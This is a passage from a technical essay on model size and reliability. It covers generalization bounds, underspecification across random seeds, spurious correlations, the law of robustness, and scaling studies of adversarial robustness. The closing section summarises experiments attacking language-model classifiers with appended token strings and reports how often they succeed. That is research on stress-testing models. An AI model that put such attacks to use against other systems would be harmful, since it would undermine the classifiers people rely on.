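Each λᵢ measures how sharply the training loss rises when the parameters move in one direction, and α sets the threshold for what counts as sharp. If a model has three parameters, with λ values of 100, 1 and 0.01, and α is 1, the sum is 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01, so the model has about 1.5 effective parameters. In one of Wilson's examples, as the layers of an image classifier get wider, the effective dimension rises until the network can fit the training data and then falls, along with the error on new images. The measure is only a guide, because rewriting the same model in different units can change it.

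A preference for simple solutions can keep even a high-degree polynomial from overfitting. Wilson fits a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that doubles for each higher power of x. It fits a simple curve to simple data, but it can also pass through data that are pure noise. In another test, on training sets of 10 to 100 points, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of the same degree. Larger neural networks often seem to have a stronger preference for simple solutions, and Wilson calls the reason for this "a fascinating open question".

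### Counting bits instead of parameters

A different family of bounds measures the length of the shortest available description of the trained model. Suppose that, before seeing any data, somebody fixes a code that gives every possible model its own string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. For any one model chosen in advance, the chance that its error on n independent examples understates its true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Now allow a model with a K-bit string a risk of δ × 2^(−K). Because of the way the code works, these risks add up to no more than δ over all models. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ × 2^(−K) and solving for t gives

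gap ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for every model at once, including the one the training algorithm picks. The formula does not include the number of parameters. The description may also leave out anything fixed before the data arrived, such as the architecture and the program that runs the model.

With a million examples and 99 percent confidence (δ = 0.01), the formula gives these limits:

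| What the description has to specify | Bits (K) | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 100 ready-made models the team chose | 7 | 0.002 |
| A heavily compressed network | 10,000 | 0.06 |
| The control network with 13,305 parameters, at 16 bits each | 212,880 | 0.27 |
| A network with a billion parameters, at 16 bits each | 16 billion | 74 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 74 on the gap places no limit on the large network's errors on new cases. That bound comes from writing out every parameter, and a shorter description of the same network might give a useful one. The bound for the small control network is also weak, since it allows errors on 27 percent of new cases even if the network made none in training.

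The same arithmetic applies when people or programs use test results to make choices. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, worries that researchers have reused a few popular datasets so often that successful networks may be overfitted to them. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses description length to explain why AI agents that do machine-learning research tend not to overfit the data they use to check their models. If everything an agent takes from 50,000 checking examples has to fit into 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, the agent takes about 312 bits, and the gap is at most about 5 percentage points at 99 percent confidence.

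A network with millions of parameters can have a short description because most of its numbers need not come from the data. Its initial weights θ₀ are random, and a short seed is enough to regenerate them. Researchers can then restrict training to a limited set of directions by writing the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where P is a fixed matrix generated from another seed and w is a short list of numbers. Training adjusts only w. If w has 5,000 entries and each takes one of four values, 10,000 bits describe the whole network, whatever its nominal size. Wilson cites a result of this kind for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. It guarantees an error of at most 16.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence, for a network with millions of parameters.

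That guarantee applies to a network trained to be compressible. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound the error of an ordinary network without changing it. They train a second network that has a good error bound, and count how often the two networks give different answers on fresh, unlabelled images. The original network's error can't exceed the second network's error plus the rate of disagreement. They applied this method to ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

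| Basis of the guarantee | Highest error it allows |
|---|---|
| Magnitude of the network's weights | 3.8 × 10²¹ percent |
| Dividing the possible inputs into regions | 90.6 percent |
| Compressed stand-in | 35.1 percent |
| Stand-in with randomised weights | 28.1 percent |
| Stand-in checked on examples left out of its training | 17.4 percent |

The network's measured error was 5.84 percent. Guessing would give 90 percent, so the first two guarantees are useless, and the others are informative but loose. Bazinet and colleagues first trained the compressed stand-in on half of the data, so its final description, about 0.03 kilobytes, covers only the little it learned from the rest. Much of that guarantee therefore comes from checking a nearly finished network on data it had not seen. Testing the original network directly on the 10,000 images of the standard test set would have been simpler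 and given a stronger guarantee, since a measured error of 5.84 percent on that many images supports a limit of about 6.4 percent at the same confidence.

### Language models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first meaningful bounds of this type for language models. They proved that a compressed version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, would be wrong in its first guess at the next token at most 96.41 percent of the time. Random guessing is wrong 99.99 percent of the time, so the guarantee is only slightly better than chance. Compression damaged the model, which often wrote ungrammatical text, and the uncompressed original had no meaningful bound.

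They also reported that larger models had better bounds on the same data, but the differences were tiny. In bits per token, where lower is better, the bound was 12.12 for the smallest model and 12.01 for one with 849 million parameters. The bounds on wrong first guesses showed no steady trend. These results are good evidence that a model can have seven times as many parameters without a worse bound, but only weak evidence that the extra parameters will improve it.

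A later paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), treated each token as a data point instead of each document. Having 1.2 trillion tokens allowed much longer descriptions of the models, so it was enough to round the parameters of existing models to about two bits. For Meta's LLaMA2, the bound on wrong first guesses was 47.5 percent with 7 billion parameters and 58.3 percent with 70 billion.

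Here size did loosen the bound, roughly as the formula above shows. At two bits per parameter, the larger model takes 140 billion bits and the smaller one 14 billion. Over 1.2 trillion tokens, these allow gaps of about 20 and 6 percentage points. The larger model fits the data better, but that recovers only a few of the 14 points between them. So opponents of large models are right that a larger model gets a weaker guarantee when the amount of data and the number of bits per parameter are fixed.

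In practice, though, developers usually train larger models on more data. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) considered models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that stays constant as the models grow and is close to the most efficient for a fixed computing budget. For a typical case with three bits per parameter, they calculated that the generalization gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token. A nat is a unit of prediction loss, and a loss 1.8 nats higher means giving the right token about a sixth as much probability. The training loss was about 2 nats, compared with 11 for guessing.

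Their claim that the gap shrinks with scale has two parts. The first is that in larger models, the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the parameters does less damage. Both effects tighten the bound slightly, but the bound's largest terms do not fall if the number of bits per parameter is fixed. The second part estimates how much information a model absorbs during training, using the area between its falling loss curve and its final loss. In the models they measured, this amount grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. If that continues, a model four times as large, trained on four times as much data, absorbs only twice as much information, or half as much per token.

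The inequality is a theorem, but the improvement with scale depends on trends measured in one family of models. At the sizes Finzi and colleagues tested, the estimate based on absorbed information gave weaker guarantees than counting the stored bits. They expect it to start giving stronger guarantees at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. They do not know why the loss curves have the shape that produces the trend.

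In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a similar measurement for image classifiers. They trained a network on the first block of data, recorded how many bits it took to encode the next block's labels using its predictions, added that block to the training data, and repeated this through the last block. From the total, they subtracted the number of bits the final network would need to encode the same labels. Across 540 networks on CIFAR-10, the result had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap in classification error, compared with only 0.08 for an earlier estimate of the information held in the parameters. The new measure therefore looks useful for comparing image classifiers, though nobody has yet shown that it works for language models.

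The accompanying theorem is much weaker than the correlation. It covers a finite, fixed test set instead of all future data, and its description must specify which examples went into the training set. That takes so many bits that the bound never rules out a test error of 100 percent. The bound excludes only outcomes less likely than any single split of the examples, and one split can put every right answer in the training set and every wrong one in the test set.

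### How far the bounds are from one in a billion

For a model that makes no errors at all in training, a sharper formula is available:

error ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With K = 0 and δ = 0.05, the bound becomes 3/n, the rule for failure-free testing. K is 0 when the model was chosen before the data arrived, because nothing is left to specify. Such a model needs about 4.6 billion error-free examples to guarantee, with 99 percent confidence, at most one error in a billion. Each bit of description adds 693 million examples, so a model with a 10,000-bit description needs about 6.9 trillion, and the small control network, at 16 bits per parameter, needs about 148 trillion. Better compression could lower these numbers, but without further assumptions no bound of this kind can go below the 4.6 billion required for a model fixed in advance.

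The claim that learning theory cannot justify confidence at the highest reliability levels is therefore correct, even for small networks, though the guarantee is harder to obtain for a large network that nobody can compress. Scorzato doubts that anyone can properly assess the reliability of such complex models, but he agrees that "naive parameter counting" is no reason to dismiss them and treats reliability as a separate question.

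The bounds also concern only average error, but safety engineers need to know which inputs a model gets wrong. A model guaranteed to have at most 6 percent error could still fail on every input of one kind, such as pedestrians at night, if that kind makes up 6 percent of the data. Like a test result, the guarantee applies only to data from the same source.

The guarantee is even narrower for language models. The bounds that treat tokens as data points apply to predictions of the next token after passages in the dataset, and do not directly cover new passages. They also measure only how well a model predicts text, and an assistant that must never give a dangerous instruction could have an excellent average prediction loss and still give one. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than the prediction loss they bound.

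### Other meanings of size

When people call a model too large to trust, they may mean its number of parameters, the length of its shortest description, how much a small change in the input can change its output, or the range of behaviours that training could have produced. A model can be very high on one of these measures and very low on another.

A lookup table that gives a one-byte command for every pair of 16-bit sensor readings has 4.3 billion entries, more than many language models have parameters. If an engineer filled it in from a formula, its shortest description might be a few hundred bits, and neighbouring entries would usually be similar. If the entries are random, the description takes 34 billion bits, and a tiny change in a reading can produce any command. Both tables have the same number of entries and come from the same enormous set of possible tables.

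Engineers could still check every entry in either table. Each entry affects only one pair of readings, and a computer that compares a million entries a second with a written rule would finish in about 72 minutes. This works because there are few possible inputs and a rule to check against. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 2^80,000 possible values, so nobody could check a vision model this way, however few parameters it had.

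Tables are a poor way to store knowledge about language. Lotfi and colleagues compared compression bounds for GPT-2 with those for tables of which tokens follow which. A table based on the previous token had a bound of 10.5 bits per token. For a table based on the previous four, the bound rose to 22.4, worse than the 15.6 for random guessing, because the table had to store so many combinations. When they restricted GPT-2 to the same four tokens, it captured patterns that the table could only list case by case, and its bound was 7.9.

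A model with a short description can still be sensitive to small changes in its input. A program that checks whether the sum of an image's bits is odd takes only a few lines, yet changing any single bit reverses its answer. Whether larger networks tend to be smoother is an empirical question. The number of parameters also does not equal the number of different behaviours. The function w₁w₂x has two parameters but produces only the straight lines that one parameter could produce. In the small control network, reordering the 50 units within a layer, together with their connections, does not change what the network does. There are about 10^387 such orderings across its six layers, so at least that many arrangements of its units produce each behaviour it can have.

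A conventional program with a hundred 32-bit variables also has an enormous number of possible states, 2^3,200 or about 10^963, but nobody rejects flight software on those grounds. Short source code isn't enough to justify accepting it either, since a single wrong sign can crash an aircraft while barely changing the program's length. Engineers accept flight software because they can check it against written requirements, which a pedestrian detector would lack even if it were compressed to 10,000 bits.

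## Models that agree on test data and differ in use

Neither a clean test nor a bound from learning theory covers data from a new source. The data a component receives in use will often differ from its training data, a difference called distribution shift. Many models fit the training data, and the component's behaviour under a shift depends on which of them the algorithm happened to produce. This is the most direct way a large number of parameters could harm reliability, since a more flexible model can fit the same data in more ways.

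Suppose the red lamp is at the bottom of every signal in a training set of railway photographs. One model learns to classify signals by the colour of the lit lamp and another by its position, and both get every answer right on test photographs from the same railway. On a line where the red lamp is at the top, the model that uses position mistakes every stop signal for a clear one. Testing on more photographs from the original railway would not reveal the difference.

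In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about the same on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details such as the random initial weights, which Scorzato counts among a network's assumptions, then determine which model the developers get.

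D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a misleading cue improves the test score. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so a model that ignored them would have done worse on the test, and retraining would probably reproduce the flaw. An underspecified process instead produces some models with a flaw and some without it, all with similar test scores.

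### Retraining with a new random seed

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing little except the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. They checked that the copies scored nearly the same on ordinary test data, then compared them on stress tests, which use deliberately altered or unfamiliar data. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and BiT, a larger one first trained on a much bigger set of images.

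| Test images | Accuracy of 50 ResNet-50 copies | Accuracy of 30 BiT copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the copies, in percentage points. The ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and their scores on ordinary images barely predicted which copy would do best on pixelated ones. BiT was much more accurate on every stress test, but two BiT copies still gave different answers for 6 percent of ordinary photographs and 25 percent of ObjectNet ones.

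The researchers found the same pattern in language models. They trained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. But they differed widely in how closely they linked occupations to the gender that dominates them, with correlations to US employment statistics from 0.3 to 0.7. A model could therefore do the task well without relying heavily on the stereotype.

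The medical results were more mixed. Ten copies of an eye-disease classifier varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. For ten copies of a skin-condition classifier, chance could explain most of the extra variation between skin types. In a third study, 15 models predicted kidney injury from the records of about 700,000 patients. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed some laboratory tests, predictions changed by different amounts from model to model, and mostly for different patients. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the timestamps did just as well on the ordinary test. Developers may be able to remove a cue without losing accuracy if the model doesn't need it.

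D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained copy, not to the architecture or training method, so developers have to repeat the tests after retraining. Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a copy will pass another. Among 100 copies of BERT adapted to a reasoning task, scores on different stress tests were usually weakly correlated.

### When more parameters made the problem worse

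These experiments don't show whether a smaller model would have been safer. D'Amour and colleagues argue that a problem with more parameters than data points is inherently underspecified, but theory does not settle how much harm this does. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) cites both positive and negative theoretical results on overparameterisation under distribution shift.

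The best-known evidence against large models comes from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people are men, so a network that classifies hair colour can use gender as a cue. Sagawa and colleagues measured the error on the combination of hair colour and gender that each network handled worst.

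In one experiment, researchers trained networks of different widths with reweighting, which multiplies the loss on rare groups so that every group counts equally. The narrowest network had an error of 25.6 percent on its worst group. In networks wide enough to fit all the training data, worst-group error rose above 60 percent, even though average error fell. In a similar test with birds on land and water backgrounds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6 percent and the best overparameterised one 42.4 percent.

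Their explanation is that large models tend to fit the data in the way that requires the least memorising. One of their simulations had 3,000 training examples, and a misleading cue pointed to the right answer in 2,700 of them. A model that follows this cue has to memorise the other 300, while one that follows the genuine cue has to memorise about 480, because that cue was noisy enough to be wrong about 16 percent of the time. A model that can memorise the exceptions therefore tends to follow the misleading cue. A small model can't memorise them, and reweighting makes errors on them count for more, so it has to learn the genuine cue. Reweighting does little for a large model that already fits every example, because there is hardly any error left to multiply.

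The same reasoning suggests balancing the groups as a remedy. If the misleading cue is right only half the time, a model that follows it must memorise 1,500 examples, more than if it followed the genuine cue. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups in the simulation, larger models did better than smaller ones even on the worst group. For CelebA, they discarded examples at random until every group was as small as the rarest, which left 3.4 percent of the data. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the small network trained on all the data, and their average errors were almost the same.

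Extra parameters caused harm only with certain data and a certain training method. Without reweighting, models of every size had high worst-group error, so using a small model did not by itself prevent the problem.

### Large pretrained models

Developers now pretrain most large models on broad collections of data, then adapt them to a task. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that larger pretrained models did better on the worst group in the bird test and in a language-reasoning test, but that size made no significant difference on CelebA. In *AGRO* (2022), larger pretrained language models had higher average and worst-group accuracy on the same reasoning test, but the gap between the two did not change.

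*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models that match images with text. The models had to ignore one misleading cue on CelebA and two on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of city and country vehicles. The UrbanCars cues were the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The table shows how strongly two features of the models correlated with their accuracy.

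| | Ordinary ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, one misleading cue | Worst group, two misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in the size of the image network. Larger versions did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On the worst UrbanCars group, they did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. Individual results varied widely, and in one series accuracy went from 82 to 34 to 50 percent as the network grew. The results vary too much to be strong evidence that size does harm, but they are good evidence that it doesn't protect reliably. Three models with ImageNet scores between 83 and 85 percent scored 31, 74 and 86 percent on the worst group.

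The training data seemed to matter more. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 79 percent on the worst UrbanCars group, while models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54 percent. Sarridis and colleagues credit the filtering alone, but the two averages cover different architectures, so architecture may account for part of the gap.

Training on varied data can also make a model worse at ordinary cases. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers adapted models with 7 and 11 billion parameters to a growing variety of misleading cues. Both models improved on kinds of cue that were absent from their training, but got worse on ordinary images. D'Amour and colleagues had expected no such trade-off where underspecification was the main problem.

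### How far ordinary accuracy predicts the rest

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports a more encouraging result. Across many models and several kinds of shift in the data, including new satellite images and wildlife photographs, models that were more accurate on ordinary test data were also more accurate after the shift. The relationship was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and one set of tissue images.

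This is compatible with the results of D'Amour and colleagues. From ResNet-50 to BiT, accuracy rises by 10 points on ImageNet and 26 on ObjectNet. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, which have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, the correlation between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy was only 0.22, with an interval that included zero. Ordinary accuracy helps developers choose between good and mediocre models, but not between models that are nearly equal. Even when the correlation is strong, accuracy can still drop a lot on new data.

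Models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data can even do worse when the data shifts. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can cause this. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compares scores on pairs of shifted test sets after removing the effect of ordinary accuracy. Scores on some pairs were positively correlated and on others negatively, and the sign for a given pair could differ between models.

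### Differences between copies of recent models

Recent models can still vary with the random seed. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser built on a 2-billion-parameter language model six times, each time from the same starting weights, using 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a separate collection of speech, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy with the best audiobook score did worst.

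Three copies of the model with 8 billion parameters differed by up to 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. The larger model looks steadier, but three copies would normally span only about two-thirds of the range of six, and three runs are too few to be sure. Adding 500 hours of harder, more varied recordings made the seed matter less for most measures of how unequally the system treated different groups of speakers. Increasing the clean recordings from 100 to 460 hours had made it matter more, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

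Results for language models conflict. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained ten copies of a model, each with a different random seed, at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At that level, two copies choose the same answer about 62 percent of the time if four answers are equally popular.

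In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark accuracy varied greatly among models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when only their initial weights differed. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports much less variation in an average over several benchmarks. For models trained on randomly selected data, the standard deviation across three seeds was about 0.5 points at 1.34 billion parameters and less than 0.1 at 3.33 billion. An average can hide differences on single benchmarks, and three seeds give only a rough estimate of the variation. A trillion-parameter model is more than a hundred times larger than any of these, and versions of it trained from different seeds might agree more closely or less.

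*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that changing a model's initial weights or the order of its training data made no difference to its accuracy on familiar data. The same changes often shifted accuracy on unfamiliar data by at least 10 percent, and in the most extreme case by more than 90 percent.

### Small models and wrong features

Defenders of large models can reply that small ones are underdetermined too. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic model with just two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts reveal only that difference. With β = 0.6 and D = 2, the growth rate is 0.1, and it is also 0.1 with β = 0.15 and D = 20. The share of the population infected at the peak is

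1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD),

which is 1.5 percent in the first case and 30 percent in the second. Both versions fit the early data equally well, and their forecasts differ by a factor of 20.

Linear models can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 of them to predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different choice among genetic variants that people tend to inherit together. The models performed about equally well on British test subjects but varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The correlation between a model's performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

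Some small models have only one best solution, so retraining always gives the same result, but that result can still be wrong. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an object's shape gave the right answer about 85 percent of the time, while its colour gave it 98 percent of the time in training and 2 percent in the shifted test. A model that could use both cues reached nearly 99 percent in training and fell to 14 percent after the shift, while one restricted to shape stayed near 85 percent throughout. A developer who went by the ordinary test score would choose the model that failed after the shift. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a misleading cue can reduce error on ordinary test data, so a model can come to rely on such cues because of the data as well as its size.

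A larger parameter count gives a network more capacity to memorise exceptions. Suppose the railway's engineers add a few training photographs from the line where the red lamp is at the top. If glare makes the colour hard to read in many of the other pictures, a large network might memorise the new ones and keep relying on the lamp's position. With equal numbers of photographs from both lines, position would give the right answer only half the time, and using colour would require less memorising.

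If a signal-reading model receives colour and position as two separate measurements, engineers can delete position, as D'Amour and colleagues did with the hospital timestamps. Deleting it from a photograph is harder, even if the network processing the photograph is small. In either case, engineers need test photographs from both lines to find out which cue the model uses.

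## Whether larger models fail less often

Spare parameters can let a network memorise awkward examples and keep relying on a misleading cue. The best theoretical reply to critics of large models is that too few parameters cause a different fault. If the training data are noisy and each example contains many numbers, a small network can fit the data closely only by becoming very sensitive to small changes in its input.

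### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved this for a broad range of models. They measured a model's sensitivity by its Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Here f is the model, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. On the scale they use, outputs lie between −1 and 1, and unrelated inputs are usually at least a distance of 1 apart. If L is about 1, the output changes a lot only when the input changes about as much as one unrelated example differs from another. If L is 10, a change a tenth as large can be enough at the model's most sensitive point.

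The theorem concerns a model with p parameters and n training examples, each consisting of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. If the model fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, then with high probability L is at least of order

√(nd/p).

Noise is the part of a label that no model could predict from the input, such as a random labelling mistake. A model whose training error falls below the noise level must have memorised some of the noise. "Of order" means the formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, and a factor for how far the training error has fallen below the noise level.

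Suppose there are a million training examples with 1,000 numbers each, so nd is 1 billion. A model with 10 million parameters must have a sensitivity of at least order 10, because √(1 billion / 10 million) = 10. With a billion parameters, the theorem allows a sensitivity of order 1. A million parameters, one per example, would generally be enough to fit the data exactly, but the sensitivity would then be at least of order 32.

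The proof requires some noise in the labels, parameters that are not extremely large, and a model whose output changes only slightly when a parameter changes slightly. It also requires the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with low sensitivity gives almost the same output for nearly all inputs. Many high-dimensional distributions have this property, including bell-shaped distributions and points spread evenly over a sphere. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, but nobody knows how well real photographs fit this description.

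The proof starts with random labels, about half of them +1 and half −1, and a single function chosen before seeing the data. Because the function is nearly constant, either the set of inputs where it returns +1 or the set where it returns −1 has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). The function can match every label only if a sizeable fraction of the n examples land in that improbable set, which happens with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²).

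A training algorithm can choose from many functions, however. If it has N candidates, the chance that at least one of them fits is at most N times as large, or

e^(log N − nd/L²).

For a model with p parameters of limited precision, log N is roughly proportional to p. A close fit is therefore extremely unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives L ≥ √(nd/p). The description-length bound also came from adding up small risks, but there a larger set of candidates weakened the guarantee about new data, whereas here a large set makes a smooth fit possible.

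### Why size is necessary but not sufficient

The theorem sets a minimum sensitivity but no maximum. Multiplying the weights in a network's last layer by 1,000 makes the network 1,000 times as sensitive without adding a parameter.

A model can be large, smooth and a perfect fit to its training data without having learned anything useful, as a construction in Bubeck and Sellke's paper shows. They place a smooth bump at each training example, as high as that example's label, and add the bumps together. The resulting function fits the data perfectly and has a sensitivity of order 1 and n(d + 1) parameters, or about a billion in the example above. But it returns zero for any input more than a distance of 1 from every training example, which in high dimensions includes nearly every new input.

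Developers can also avoid the minimum by stopping training before the model starts to memorise noise, as Bubeck and Sellke point out. The theorem does not apply when the labels contain no noise, as when a program computes them from a known formula, so it gives no reason to enlarge a small control network trained on such labels. Training a small network to imitate a large one lowers the minimum by at most a logarithmic factor, so it does not get around the result.

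Bubeck and Sellke applied their formula to real images in a discussion they call "highly speculative". ImageNet has about 14 million images of roughly 200,000 numbers each, but real photographs vary in far fewer ways than that. Assuming that the effective number of dimensions is about a hundredth as large, they estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained to be robust on ImageNet at the time had 100 million to a billion. Bubeck and Sellke also cite another group's estimate of about 40 effective dimensions, though they doubt that it suits their purpose. With 40 dimensions, the formula requires only 560 million parameters, which is within the range of existing networks. Because the result depends so heavily on the estimated number of dimensions, the formula gives engineers little help in choosing a size.

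Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about the inputs and required only that they lie in a bounded region. Their minimum sensitivity is of order √(n/p), which is smaller by a factor of √d. In the example, a model with a million parameters could have a sensitivity of order 1. They note that researchers have fitted the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 robustly with about a million parameters, although nd would be about 154 million if each of an image's 3,072 numbers counted as a dimension.

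They also proved that the sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/d), however many parameters the model has. For a million examples with 1,000 numbers each, this bound is about 1 and hardly matters. With five numbers per example, it is about 16, because a million examples crowd together in five dimensions and close neighbours often have different noisy labels. Wu and colleagues state that having many parameters is necessary but not sufficient for a smooth fit.

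Two papers from 2026 extend these results. The Lipschitz constant measures only how steep a model is at its steepest point, and the model can be almost flat everywhere else. One of the papers, by von Berg and colleagues, studied the average distance from an input to the nearest one that a classifier labels differently. They proved that a classifier with about as many parameters as training examples has a small average distance if it fits noisy labels closely, and that a large average distance requires about nd parameters.

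Von Berg and colleagues trained networks with layers of 128 to 2,048 units until they classified at least 99 percent of the training images correctly. The average distance grew with width and then levelled off. Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images was still only about 50 percent, so the networks had become more stable but were still unreliable. The researchers leave open whether size can ever be sufficient. Earlier work had shown that size is sufficient in one simplified model of training but not in another.

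More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected the law to errors on new inputs that someone has altered. If σ² is the noise level, R the average squared error on the training data and ρ the size of the alteration, then the error on altered new inputs exceeds the error on altered training inputs by at least

σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

Suppose σ² is 0.25 and a model with L = 1 fits its training data perfectly. For alterations of size 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. Smoothness keeps the training error low when the inputs are altered, but it doesn't correct predictions based on memorised noise. More and colleagues found that, over all models with a given sensitivity, the minimum is still of order n^(1/d) when the inputs can be altered. Among models with small errors, the minimum also depends on the size of the alteration.

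These theorems undermine any general claim that more parameters make a model more fragile. They don't give a failure rate for any model, so only experiments can show whether larger models fail less often.

### Attacks on image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model fail. The standard defence is adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging alteration to each training example and trains the model on the altered version.

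The clearest evidence on size comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained image classifiers of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, with the same method of adversarial training. The training sets held 5 million to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, and the attacker could change each pixel value by up to about 3 percent of its range. One formula they fitted to the results was

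loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The values of B and E depend on the quality of the images. Larger networks resisted attack better, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. More and better data also helped. A network a third the size of the previous record-holder did about one percentage point better with the same amount of computation.

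Their best classifier got 26 percent of the attacked images wrong, although the best classifiers get almost every ordinary CIFAR-10 image right. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 percent. From a small test with volunteers, they estimated that people would also get about 90 percent of attacked images right, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer match their labels. To match people, a classifier would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations in training, which would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues had similarly found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that extra computing power improves robustness less than it improves ordinary accuracy.

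*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, across a range of public image models, the average success rate of attacks fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The smaller models failed nearly 50 percent of the time and the largest less than 15 percent. However, the models also differed in their training data and methods, which may account for part of the trend. The average also included random changes, masks and ordinary image corruptions, which are easier to withstand than an alteration designed for a particular model.

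### Attacks on language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on text in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They used Pythia models, which share an architecture and training data, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They adapted each model to tasks such as detecting spam, using 20,000 examples per task. They then attacked each model by adding a short, often meaningless string of tokens to texts it had classified correctly.

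When models had not been trained against attacks, size helped on some tasks and not on others. In judging whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. In detecting spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. In comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

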